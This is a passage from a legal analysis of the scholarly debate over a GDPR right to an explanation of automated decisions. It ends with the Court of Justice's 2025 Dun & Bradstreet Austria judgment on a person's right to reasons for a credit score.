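| Commission proposal, 2012 | Suitable measures, "such as" human intervention | Specific information and human intervention |
| Parliament committee, 2013 | Human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it | Specific information and human assessment |
| Council draft, 2014 | Suitable measures, "such as" human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | An explanation of the decision, among other safeguards |
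| GDPR, 2016 | Suitable measures, "at least" human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | An explanation of the decision, among other safeguards |

The Parliament wanted the explanation in the article, the Council wanted it in the recital, and the final law followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the legislators intentionally made it non-binding. This drafting history is their best evidence on Article 22, because a court that required an explanation under Article 22(3) would give people something the Parliament asked for and failed to get.

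However, the Parliament's proposal differed from the right that scholars later debated. The committee's text would have banned decisions with serious effects if they rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. It required a human assessment, "including an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment". Under that rule, an employee of the phone operator would have had to review CK's application and then tell her why the company was refusing it. The explanation was part of a system of compulsory human review, and the legislators dropped the whole system. They may have thought human review too expensive, for example, which would be little evidence of their view on explaining decisions that a computer makes alone.

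Recital 71's list of safeguards now mentions human "intervention" instead of human "assessment", but the recital still refers to the decision reached "after such assessment". It is therefore unclear whether the controller should explain the automated decision or the one that follows a human review. Wachter and colleagues assume the phrase means the automated decision. If it means the decision after human review, then even if Recital 71 were binding, CK would have been entitled to reasons only after asking a person to review her case.

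The negotiators also changed the Council's "such as" to "at least", which made the listed safeguards a minimum rather than examples. Both phrases leave room for further safeguards. These amendments concerned the safeguards for automated decisions, so they are at most indirect evidence of what a person can learn through the right of access.

### Why a notice cannot contain the reasons

Goodman and Flaxman's claim is weakest where it relies on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" from Articles 13 and 14. A notice under Article 13 comes before the decision, so it can't explain that decision. This objection, which Wachter and colleagues call the "timeline problem", seems decisive.

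The argument from timing is weaker for Article 14. Wachter and colleagues mention in passing that the rule on data from third parties introduces "some ambiguities", since the controller may have a month to give notice. A credit agency could in principle calculate a score on the day it received someone's data and inform her three weeks later, when it would already have a result to explain, provided it had not passed the score on in the meantime. Article 14 may still require only a general description, but that conclusion would have to rest on its wording rather than on timing.

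They also object to combining the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14 with the safeguards in Article 22(3). Since Articles 13 and 14 do not refer to Article 22(3), one cannot combine the "logic involved" from one provision with the safeguards from another to create a right that neither contains. This is a good answer to Goodman and Flaxman, but it doesn't settle what the "logic involved" means when a person asks for it after a refusal.

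### The wording of the right of access

Earlier claims had made little use of Article 15, and Wachter and colleagues themselves developed the case for basing the right on it before arguing against it. A person can make an access request after a decision, so the timeline problem does not apply. They accept that this makes a right to an explanation of a past decision plausible "at first glance", but argue from the wording that Article 15 requires only a system-level explanation.

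Wachter and colleagues argue that the phrase "envisaged consequences" would be incoherent if it applied to a decision the controller had already made. The controller would have to predict how the decision would affect one particular person, including what other companies might do with it. But this does not seem incoherent in a case like CK's. A low credit score can keep causing trouble after the first refusal, and she might well want to know whether the next phone operator would receive the same score. Also, "envisaged" describes the consequences, not the logic.

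Wachter and colleagues reply to this last point that the provision has to make sense as a whole, so "logic involved" should be as general and forward-looking as the terms around it. Reading a list this way is usually sensible, but the items in this one already differ a good deal, since they are a fact (that automated decision-making exists), a method and a forecast.

They also rely on the German version, which has *angestrebte Auswirkungen* where the English has "envisaged consequences". They translate the German as "intended consequences". On this wording, a controller has to describe what it wants to achieve with its system, which is the same for every applicant. This is probably the weakest step in the article. All the official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so the German can't decide the meaning alone. In the beef case, the Court of Justice of the European Communities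 gave the recital even less weight because it appeared only in the German text. The German version also requires a lender to explain the logic involved, which it can't do just by describing its intentions.

The contrast with Recital 71 is more persuasive. The legislators wrote of "an explanation of the decision reached" in the recital, but of "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15. Wachter and colleagues argue that it would be odd to use different words if Article 15 was also meant to give people an explanation of the decision. The different wording is evidence that the two are not the same, but information about the logic could still include how that logic applied to the person asking.

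Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that "one cannot be certain" from the wording alone, so they look at how EU countries had applied the right of access in the 1995 Data Protection Directive.

### National practice under the 1995 Directive

Wachter and colleagues base their account of France and the United Kingdom on reports that the lawyer Douwe Korff wrote for the European Commission in 2010. Disclosure in both countries covered the factors behind a decision but not their weights, largely to protect copyright and trade secrets. France required the disclosure so that people could challenge decisions. In the UK, people could insist that a company make its decision again, but they had no way to judge whether the first one was reliable.

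Section 6a of Germany's old data protection act gave people a right to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, and separately extended the ordinary right of access to the "logical structure" of the automated processing. Wachter and colleagues reason that German legislators would not have needed a separate right to the reasons for a decision if the Directive's "logic involved" had already covered them.

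This is a good argument, but their own footnotes weaken it. One German commentator found it unclear whether the extended right of access concerned the process or the decision, and thought the two rights required about the same amount of disclosure. According to the footnotes, German judges in the litigation over the credit agency SCHUFA also interpreted the right of access as giving a limited explanation after a decision, even though the Federal Court of Justice let the agency keep its formula secret in 2014.

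Austria, where CK's case later arose, required controllers to describe the logical course of an automated decision on request, in terms anyone could understand. The Austrian Data Protection Commission usually took this to mean an account of how the system worked. In December 2007, however, it wrote that the duty also covered the criteria and their weights, so that a person could understand how the decision was reached. It added that trade secrets might limit the disclosure and that it would have to weigh them case by case. These remarks were hypothetical, because the applicant had invoked only the general right of access. In another case, the Commission found no individual automated decision, because the criteria described a peer group and not the applicant, and it concluded that the controller did not owe her an account of the logic. Wachter and colleagues call the Austrian decisions vague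 and in some ways contradictory.

They conclude that people could generally learn something about how a system worked but got "little to no information" about the reasons for their own result. The national examples support this only in part. By their own account of German law, a person could find out which data and features the agency had considered in making the decision, which they classify as part of an explanation of a specific decision. National authorities were fairly consistent in protecting formulas and weights, but less consistent about limiting people to a general description.

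In more than twenty years, courts had also said little about the "logic involved", and Korff's report urged the EU to clarify it. The Directive left each country to write its own law, whereas the GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, a difference that Goodman and Flaxman had stressed. What a French or German authority once accepted under national law is therefore only a weak guide to the GDPR's meaning.

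Wachter and colleagues thought that the GDPR might give people even less than the Directive had. They admitted that the Directive's phrase about the logic of processing data "concerning him" was more open to interpretation than Article 15. They took the new references to envisaged consequences, and the overlap with the notification duties, as signs that the legislators wanted the right of access to cover only general information. But the legislators also added the word "meaningful", so one could as easily infer that they wanted people to get more.

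### What Wachter and colleagues conceded

The article's argument is more qualified than its title, which states that the right "does not exist". Wachter and colleagues accept that the GDPR gives people what they call a "right to be informed". Under this right, a controller must disclose that it makes automated decisions and explain how its system works, although trade secrets may limit what it has to reveal.

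Wachter and colleagues also describe four ways people might still obtain explanations of individual decisions. Countries could pass their own laws, as Germany had done, or companies could offer explanations voluntarily. Courts could also find the right in Article 22(3) or in Article 15. Wachter and colleagues consider the last two the most plausible, although on the same page they call a right under Article 15 "plausible (but unlikely)". The Court of Justice had to interpret Article 15 in CK's case.

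Wachter and colleagues even set out the argument a court might use to find a right to an explanation in Article 22(3). The rights to express a view, to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision are of little use to someone who cannot understand how the decision was made. A court could add that the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee a fair trial and an effective remedy, which are hard to obtain when nobody can examine the evidence. This is a serious argument, and Wachter and colleagues do not refute it. They treat it as a prediction about what courts might do, and maintain that the law did not contain the right in 2017. That distinction matters less than it may seem, because a court that interprets the GDPR normally states what it has meant all along.

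Later in 2017, Wachter and colleagues repeated the claim that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to an explanation, without these qualifications, in their paper on counterfactual explanations. They listed this as the first of four barriers to opening the "black box".

### What they wanted the law to say

Wachter and colleagues called what they had found "a critical gap in transparency and accountability" and worried that the GDPR would prove "toothless". Their article ends with eight recommendations, most of them for changes to the GDPR's wording before it took effect in 2018.

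If the legislators wanted people to have explanations, they should write the right into Article 22(3) and specify what a controller has to provide. The weights of the features, the decision tree and the general logic might be enough. Wachter and colleagues added that legislators should seriously consider the risk to innovation of requiring every system to be one that humans can interpret. They also wanted the legislators to:

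- define the terms of Article 15(1)(h), and make clear whether it covers individual decisions;
- stop controllers from avoiding the rules by giving a human a nominal role;
- clarify which effects count as significant, and when a contract makes an automated decision "necessary";
- state plainly that Article 22 prohibits such decisions outside its exceptions, so that people do not have to object to them first.

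The remaining proposals were more research into explanations and their alternatives, and audits of automated systems. A trusted third party could examine the reasons for individual decisions without the company having to show customers its formula.

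## How did other scholars find a right to an explanation in the same text?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi wanted the EU to add a right to an explanation to the GDPR. Over the next two years, several other legal scholars argued that the GDPR already contained one. They relied on the same articles and recital, but disagreed about which provision created the right and how much a controller had to disclose.

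### Information that a person can use

Selbst and Powles start from the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13, 14 and 15. They call this a right to an explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not", and complain that Wachter and colleagues never analyse what "meaningful information" means.

Selbst and Powles conclude that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, because these articles set out her rights. They think this must be true, and offer the rest of their reading as an argument. They would judge the information by what she can do with it. At a minimum, it should let her exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They cite Article 12 in support, which requires controllers to "facilitate the exercise of data subject rights".

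Selbst and Powles also compare translations. Where the English text has "meaningful", the German has *aussagekräftige* (informative), and the French and Dutch have words for "useful". Wachter and colleagues had also relied on the German text, to interpret "envisaged consequences". Selbst and Powles have better evidence here because all three translations they cite fit their reading.

The invented lender's misleading list of average factors would fail their test, but the letter about the missed payment in March would let the applicant contest the refusal. In another of their examples, a person understands a decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. The letter might not be enough for that, because it covers only the applicant's own record and not how the lender treats other people. Their minimum may therefore require more than the reasons for one decision.

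Selbst and Powles don't want to turn the test into a fixed list. A rule that controllers must always name the principal factors, for example, might exclude neural networks that could be usefully explained in another way. But without a list, a controller can't be sure in advance that its explanation is good enough, and Wachter and colleagues had objected to fining companies for breaching duties that weren't clearly defined.

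Selbst and Powles also have a good answer to the argument from the shared wording. Wachter and colleagues read the notification duties narrowly mainly because those duties apply before a decision is made, and that reason doesn't apply to a request made under Article 15 after the decision. The same words can require different information at different times, just as a bank's duty to tell a customer her balance produces a different figure each month.

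They weaken this answer by citing draft guidelines in which the Working Party wrote that controllers should already have given the Article 15 information in their notices. If so, an access request would add little. Selbst and Powles think a controller could already explain an individual decision when it gives notice, but an operator still waiting for the credit agency's data can't do that.

They leave open what "envisaged consequences" means. The words may refer only to what the lender will do with the result, such as offer a loan at a certain rate. Or they may qualify the whole phrase, in which case the controller would always have to explain how its logic applies to the particular person asking.

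### The right to contest a decision

In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave rely on Article 22(3), which lets a person contest an automated decision. They argue that a person can't properly contest a decision if the controller withholds the reasons for it, so a fair procedure arguably includes giving reasons.

Mendoza and Bygrave take their idea of fairness from the legal scholar Denis Galligan. On this view, people ought to know how those with power over them will treat them, and decision-makers ought to apply their criteria consistently. Mendoza and Bygrave add that giving reasons helps reduce errors and bias, and shows respect for the person.

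Article 22(3) plainly grants a right to contest automated decisions, but it leaves open what a controller must do to make that right usable. It therefore needs interpreting, despite the claim that it is too clear for that. Maja Brkan makes the same argument in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2019, and calls a right to contest without any explanation "an empty shell". Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, also uses the right to contest to determine how much transparency the law requires.

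The right to contest a decision seems the most persuasive basis for an explanation, but Article 22(3) does not grant that right where a law authorises the decision. It is also unclear when the controller would have to give its reasons. An operator might wait until CK objected, have an employee review her application, and then explain only the employee's decision.

Mendoza and Bygrave concede part of the argument from timing. They accept that Article 13 concerns only information given before a decision, but they find no such limit in Articles 14 or 15.

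### Reading the articles together

Wachter and colleagues had examined the safeguards, the notices and the right of access separately. Other scholars objected to this method.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé (2017) titled their paper *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* in reply to the earlier article's title. They think the problem with decision-making algorithms is that the people affected, and sometimes the controller, cannot read or understand them. They use "legibility" to mean that information is both available and comprehensible to a person. Reading Articles 13 to 15 with Article 22, they conclude that a controller must make legible both the "architecture" of its system (how it is built) and its "implementation" (how the controller uses it in practice).

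For a lender, the architecture might include the factors in the score and how the formula combines them. The implementation might include the pass mark, what happens to applicants just below it, and whether staff ever overrule the computer. An applicant who knew all this could question the whole arrangement, which a letter about March would not let her do. But she might still not learn that the lender had recorded a missed payment for her, unless "implementation" includes how the lender applied the system in her case.

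Brkan argues more directly for an explanation of the individual decision. She interprets Article 22 in light of Recital 71 and reads it together with the three provisions on information. She cites as precedent *Google Spain*, the 2014 case in which the Court of Justice combined two provisions of the 1995 Directive to establish the right to be forgotten. The comparison is imperfect because one of those provisions already mentioned erasing data, whereas neither Article 15 nor Article 22 mentions an explanation.

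Brkan also answers the argument that recitals do not bind. The Court has held that it cannot use a recital to interpret provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Article 22(3) requires "at least" three safeguards, so a court that added an explanation as a fourth would not contradict it. Wachter and colleagues took the drafting history as proof that the legislators had decided against a binding right. Brkan sees the result as a compromise between disagreeing negotiators that left the decision to the Court. Selbst and Powles suggest that the legislators may have left an explanation out of Article 22 because they had already covered it in Articles 12 to 15. The drafts are consistent with any of these accounts.

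She is less convincing on the missing reference to Article 22(3) in the provisions on information. She points out that controllers must provide information about the logic "at least" in the cases covered by Article 22(1) and (4), and argues that this leaves room for a right to an explanation. But "at least" concerns which decisions the duty covers, and adds nothing to what the controller must say about each one.

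Brkan also argues that if the Court does not recognise a general right to an explanation, it should at least require one when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. General information about the system would not enable people to protect themselves if such a decision treated them unfairly.

### Recitals and guidelines as evidence

In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), written largely for American readers, Margot Kaminski says that the GDPR's rules on algorithms "include a right to explanation". She relies on the recitals and the Working Party's guidelines as evidence of what the articles' vague wording requires. Article 22 gives little detail about which measures are "suitable", so a company that wants to know would be unwise to ignore the authorities' own account of the law. Casey (2018), in a working paper for a Stanford and Vienna law forum,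 similarly treats the data protection authorities as the interpreters who matter in practice.

Kaminski links the information people should get to what they want to do with it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, a 2023 paper on explainable AI, quotes her as finding "a clear relationship" between the rights to contest, correct and erase and the transparency that the GDPR requires. People need to see a record before they can correct it, for instance, and need to know what led to a refusal before they can contest it.

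Her method describes reasonably well how companies and regulators work. It helps less with the disputed question, because both sides can cite the Working Party's contradictory guidelines. Recital 71 isn't much clearer. As Wachter and colleagues point out in their paper on counterfactuals, it gives little idea of what type of explanation the legislators intended.

### What a controller would have to disclose

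| Scholars | Main basis | What the controller would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Selbst and Powles | Articles 13 to 15 | Whatever lets the person use her rights, in a form she can understand |
| Mendoza and Bygrave | Right to contest in Article 22(3) | Reasons for the decision |
| Malgieri and Comandé | Articles 13 to 15 and 22 together | An understandable account of how the system is built and how the controller uses it |
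| Brkan | The same articles, with Recital 71 | Ideally the input data, the factors, their relative importance and the reasons; probably just the main reasons in words |
| Kaminski | The articles as the recitals and guidelines explain them | Enough to contest a decision, or to correct or erase data |

Brkan shortens her own list because she expects technical obstacles and trade secrets to hinder disclosure of the factors and their importance. But she insists that a controller cannot satisfy the law just by proving that it applied the same predetermined rules to everyone. The rule behind a speeding ticket from an automatic camera also explains the ticket, but proof of consistent treatment would not help an applicant understand a credit refusal based on a complicated model.

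None of these scholars treats disclosure of source code as the standard for an explanation. Selbst and Powles allow in a footnote that general information, without reasons for the individual decision, may be enough if the person can use it.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Wachter and colleagues describe their "right to be informed" as a limited right to an explanation of how a system works. Selbst and Powles object to that name because it sounds weaker than a "right to explanation". They also feared that the first company to face a claim under these provisions would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' 2017 article against the claimant. Both sides accept that Recital 71 creates no right by itself. In their proposals for the law, Wachter and colleagues suggested that controllers might have to disclose feature weights, which is more than Brkan expected people to get.

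Some of the later disagreement is also about words. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the GDPR contains "no general right to an explanation", partly because its rules cover only automated decisions with serious effects. Selbst and Powles could agree, since they claim the right only for such decisions. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale accepted that a right might exist but doubted it would help people much.

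The camps still disagree about what someone like CK can learn after a refusal.

### How France required explanations

A member state that authorises automated decisions by law can choose the safeguards, so it can require an explanation. France went furthest in requiring explanations of decisions by public bodies, and its main rules date from before the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

French law had long recognised a right of this kind. Mendoza and Bygrave quote the original 1978 data protection act, which gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them. A 2016 law then set out duties for public bodies. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, these duties apply whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, whether or not it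 processes personal data. A human official's involvement therefore does not remove these duties, whereas it can under Article 22.

The *Journal officiel* published the details in *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017). If the person who is the subject of a decision asks, the administration must tell her, in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
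- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to her situation;
- the operations that the system carried out.

The administration may withhold secrets that the law protects, but otherwise it must give a nearly complete explanation of the individual decision. If a French public body used the invented lender's formula, it would have to tell the applicant that her one missed payment had taken 60 points off her score. Because the formula is so simple, that answer would reveal almost all of it.

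Public bodies must also provide some information without being asked. According to Etalab (2020), then the French government's open-data office, a notice must appear on decision letters and online, stating the purpose of the processing and how to request more information. Administrations must also publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. *Les algorithmes publics*, an official guide from data.gouv.fr, adds that these duties cover decisions about companies and associations as well as people, whereas the GDPR protects only natural persons.

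When France adapted its law to the GDPR in 2018, its parliament linked the duty to explain to control over the system. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL237*, proposed that a public body must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it had applied the processing to her. The committee adopted the proposal, so a public body could not excuse itself by saying that nobody there understood the system it had bought.

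The French data protection act, as amended in 2018, gives less to customers of private companies. A company that relies on a contract or consent must disclose, on request, the rules that define the processing and the main features of its implementation, apart from protected secrets. A French applicant in CK's position could request this information, but the act does not expressly entitle her to the weights applied to her case.

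The French duties have not always produced explanations. Since 1 July 2020, a solely automated decision based on personal data has been void if the administration left out the notice. A deputy nevertheless complained in a parliamentary question to the Assemblée nationale that the national family benefits fund still appeared not to display one. The fund has also resisted disclosing its code, although a 2018 Assemblée nationale amendment lists access to source code among the safeguards for administrative decisions. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group suing over the fund's algorithm, reports that the fund was still defending the secrecy of the current version's source code in January 2026.

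Few other countries followed France. Malgieri (2019), in *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States*, compared the national laws implementing the GDPR and found specific provisions on automated decisions in nine countries, including the UK, then still a member. Most offered only the three safeguards that Article 22(3) already lists. France and Hungary stood out for giving people a right to an explanation. Germany mainly used its freedom to permit more automation. Brkan describes new German rules that allow automated decisions on some insurance claims, such as when a private health insurer applies binding rules on treatment fees.

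The French decree gives Wachter and colleagues some support, because it shows how clearly a legislature can write a right to individual reasons when it wants one. But it is weak evidence of what the GDPR means. France was regulating its own administration, including decisions about companies and decisions by officials, which Article 15 does not cover in the same way. A right that varied by country would also have helped CK little unless Austria had chosen to grant it.

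### What the courts had not decided

National courts had begun to consider the question by March 2021, when the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in a case against the ride-hailing company Ola. Mostowy (2022), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, cites the judgment as requiring an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision under Article 15, read in light of Article 22. This is close to the combined reading Brkan had proposed. The judgment did not bind courts in other countries, and in 2023 *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, written for computer scientists, still stated that no case law existed on the scope of the right.

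Before February 2025, the Court of Justice had not settled whether a person could use Article 15(1)(h) to get the reasons for an automated decision after it was made. If the credit agency owed CK reasons, it was unclear how detailed they had to be and whether she could demand enough information to check them.

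## What did the Court of Justice decide in Dun & Bradstreet Austria?

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on CK's case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. It held that she could require the credit agency to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data to arrive at her score. The Court did not require the agency to give her its formula, and thought a complex formula would be a poor explanation.

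### Two contradictory scores

After the phone operator refused her, CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency, then called Bisnode Austria, challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It claimed a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

The agency had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour. It held that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or at the very least had not properly explained why it couldn't tell her more.

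According to the information the agency sent her, CK had very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her based on a profile indicating that she could not pay €10 a month.

The 2019 decision became final, but it did not specify what the agency had to disclose. CK asked the enforcing authority, the City Council of Vienna, to carry it out. The council refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since the decision. She took the council to the Administrative Court of Vienna. The court had to work out exactly what the agency should send her, so it appointed an expert to advise.

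### What the expert thought she should get

The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had used to form the factors in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (everyone aged 30 to 39 might count the same, for instance).

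She could have used these to recalculate her own score. The expert added a list of other scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true. In the Opinion that preceded the judgment, the Advocate General describes this as full, non-anonymised information on at least 25 comparable people.

The Vienna court agreed that CK needed all this. It reasoned that if she couldn't check what the agency told her, any controller could send false information and the right of access would be useless. But the comparison list would have exposed other people's data, and the agency maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret.

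In February 2022 the Vienna court therefore referred six questions, most with several parts. It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must enable the person to contest the decision, and whether it must enable her to verify that the decision was based on what the controller told her. The other questions concerned trade secrets and other people's data.

The Court of Justice suspended the case for over a year while it decided *SCHUFA*. In December 2023, it held in that case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Vienna court kept its questions because they remained unanswered after that judgment.

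### The Advocate General's proposal

Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour delivered his opinion on 12 September 2024. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a non-binding answer before the judges decide. In a footnote on the academic debate, he cited Goodman and Flaxman, Wachter and colleagues, and Selbst and Powles, but he sided with Selbst and Powles on the main point. He wrote that "meaningful information" must be understood "functionally", according to whether it lets the person understand the result and use her rights.

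He reasoned that people can't properly understand technical information without an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result in her case. The controller should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and give the reasons for the outcome.

The Advocate General did not think the controller had to disclose the algorithm, because details that only an expert can follow would not help the person use her rights. In his view, not requiring disclosure would also avoid most conflicts with trade secrets. The controller could still volunteer the technical details, provided it also explained the decision in a way she could understand.

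Richard de la Tour agreed with the Vienna court that CK should be able to check the explanation. He said the information had to be complete enough to show "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, praised the clarity of the Opinion but doubted that an explanation could be both this simple and this complete. Richard de la Tour had also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases might help. AlgoSoc pointed out that such examples could put a decision in context without proving how the controller had reached it. It thought a strict test might lead companies to use simpler models for important decisions, but the Court did not adopt the test.

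### From "meaningful information" to an explanation

The Court considered the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h). It first combined the Vienna court's questions about content into the single question of whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied. The Court's answer does not use the word "exhaustive".

To interpret the wording of Article 15(1)(h), the Court compared eight language versions of "meaningful" (paragraphs 40 to 43). The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The German and English words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so a controller can't choose the least demanding one. It also combined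 the meanings of "logic", for which the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish one for "principles". Article 15(1)(h) therefore covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a result automatically.

As context, the Court noted in paragraph 46 that the same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14. It also relied on the plain-language duty in Article 12(1).

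The Court based the right to an explanation mainly on the purpose of the right of access (paragraphs 51 to 58). It had already held in earlier cases that this right exists so that people can check that their data are correct and that the processing is lawful, and can then use their other rights, such as having data corrected or erased. In paragraph 55, it added that for automated decisions the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). The Court reasoned that those rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for the decision "before expressing their point of view or contesting the decision".

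Mendoza and Bygrave's argument from the right to contest left it unclear when an operator would have to give its reasons. The word "before" settles the timing. Under paragraph 56, CK is entitled to the reasons before she contests the decision, if she asks for them.

In paragraph 57, the Court read Recital 71 to mean that a person subject to an automated decision must have the right to obtain an explanation "of that decision". The Court left out the recital's ambiguous words "after such assessment" and did not discuss whether they refer to a human review. It then adopted the Advocate General's phrase "a genuine right to an explanation" and his reference to "the result of that decision".

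The Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15(1)(h) rather than on the recital. This has a practical advantage over basing it on Article 22(3), which does not cover automated decisions authorised by law. The ruling refers to automated decisions under Article 22(1) in general, so the right should cover those decisions too.

In paragraph 58, the Court defined the right as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court repeated this definition in its formal answer.

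### What the explanation has to contain

The Court wrote in paragraph 59 that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller therefore can't meet its duty by sending so much detail that the reader gives up. But the Court referred to a "complex" formula, and the invented lender's has only three factors. A letter that set it out beside the applicant's own figures might well be a good explanation.

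In support, the Court quoted the Working Party's advice on simple explanations, under which controllers do "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm. It left out the sentence about understanding the reasons for the decision, as Wachter and colleagues had in 2017, although the Advocate General had quoted it. The omission probably makes little difference, because the Court had made the same point in paragraph 56.

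The explanation must let the data subject understand which of her personal data the controller used. Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain. A lender that uses a neural network with ten million parameters owes an explanation, as the invented lender does.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested one way to give this explanation. The Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 as going beyond what the law required. The Court did not mention their paper, and it offered the method as an option for profiling cases like CK's, not as a general rule.

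The Court left the Vienna court to establish what had happened with CK's two scores. If the agency had never sent her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain it as part of her personal data. She was also entitled to an explanation of any difference between that profile and the result the agency had sent her. Under paragraph 65, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the "actual" profile, the one made for the operator. The statement about "equal weighting" could not serve as that explanation, because it described the result sent to CK and not the profile that had lost her the contract.

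The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item. CK can clearly obtain her own data, and the Court did not require the formula. It did not rule separately on the value assigned to her for each factor or on the intervals, although a statement of how different data would have changed her score might reveal something about both. If a controller objects to disclosing the comparison scores because they contain other people's data or trade secrets, it must submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

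The Court said less about verification than the Vienna court had hoped. In paragraph 63 it treated the problem as checking whether the personal data are accurate, which people can do by obtaining a copy. But even if her data were accurate, CK might still doubt that the agency had described its method truthfully. The Court did not repeat the Advocate General's proposed requirement that she receive enough information to check this.

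### What became of the arguments of 2017

| Argument | What the Court did with it |
|---|---|
| After a decision, Article 15 still gives only a system-level explanation (Wachter and colleagues) | Rejected it: the explanation covers the result too |
| "Meaningful information" in Article 15 means something other than the "explanation" in Recital 71 (Wachter and colleagues) | Rejected it, and used the recital to interpret the article |
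| The information must let people use their rights (Selbst and Powles) | Accepted it |
| People can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons (Mendoza and Bygrave, Brkan) | Accepted it, but placed the right to an explanation in Article 15 |
| A recital can't create a right by itself (both sides) | Left it intact |
| The legislators deliberately kept the explanation out of Article 22 (Wachter and colleagues) | Did not discuss the drafting history |
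| Controllers have no general duty to disclose the algorithm (both sides) | Agreed in substance |
| Article 12(7) limits notices to a "meaningful overview" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) | Did not mention Article 12(7) |

The main claim of the 2017 article therefore failed. In a Dutch case note, *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, Ljubiša Metikoš (2025) takes the words "the result of that decision" to refute the view that Article 15 covers only how a system works in general. This seems right, because the Court also required the agency to explain a particular person's profile, which a general description of its system would not do.

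Wachter and colleagues had considered this outcome possible but unlikely. Their strongest evidence, the drafting history, concerned Article 22. The Court relied on Article 15 instead, so it did not have to decide whether it could read a right to an explanation into Article 22(3) when the legislators had refused to put one there.

Goodman and Flaxman's prediction was largely correct, but the Court gave better reasons than they did and found the right to an explanation in Article 15, which they had not relied on.

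Critics of the narrower reading had never disputed most of what remains of it after the judgment. Selbst and Powles did not want controllers to send people source code, and the Advocate General cited them when he concluded that controllers need not disclose information too technical for the person to understand. The Court also shared the view of Wachter and colleagues that the information should be simple enough for people with no technical training. They had inferred this partly from the icons in Article 12(7), whereas the Court took it from Article 12(1), which applies to access requests as well as notices.

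### How specific must the explanation be?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the existence of the right to an explanation as settled, as does most recent writing on the judgment. The disagreement is now about what a controller must include in its reply.

The Court's formal answer seems to require an explanation of the individual decision, not just of the system, because it covers the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data of the person asking. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case, also describes the right as one to an explanation of how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her". A controller that wanted to disclose as little as possible could argue that the formal answer omits the words "the result of that decision" and that "procedure and principles" describe a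 system, but this argument is not very convincing.

Radtke's *Right to explanation* concludes that the information must be specific to the decision. Loredan's student dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* (2026), finds two duties in paragraph 57, to explain how the system works and to explain the result. It notes that the Court did not make clear whether a controller should give one explanation or two. The invented lender could do both in one letter, by saying that a missed payment always takes 60 points off a score and that the applicant missed one in March.

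In *Explaining credit scores* (2025), Katja Langenbucher and Kevin Bauer, professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, say they think the Court required less than the Advocate General's Opinion proposed. The Advocate General wanted controllers to describe their criteria and the weighting of each. On Langenbucher and Bauer's reading, the Court does not require that and seems to accept counterfactuals about the individual score.

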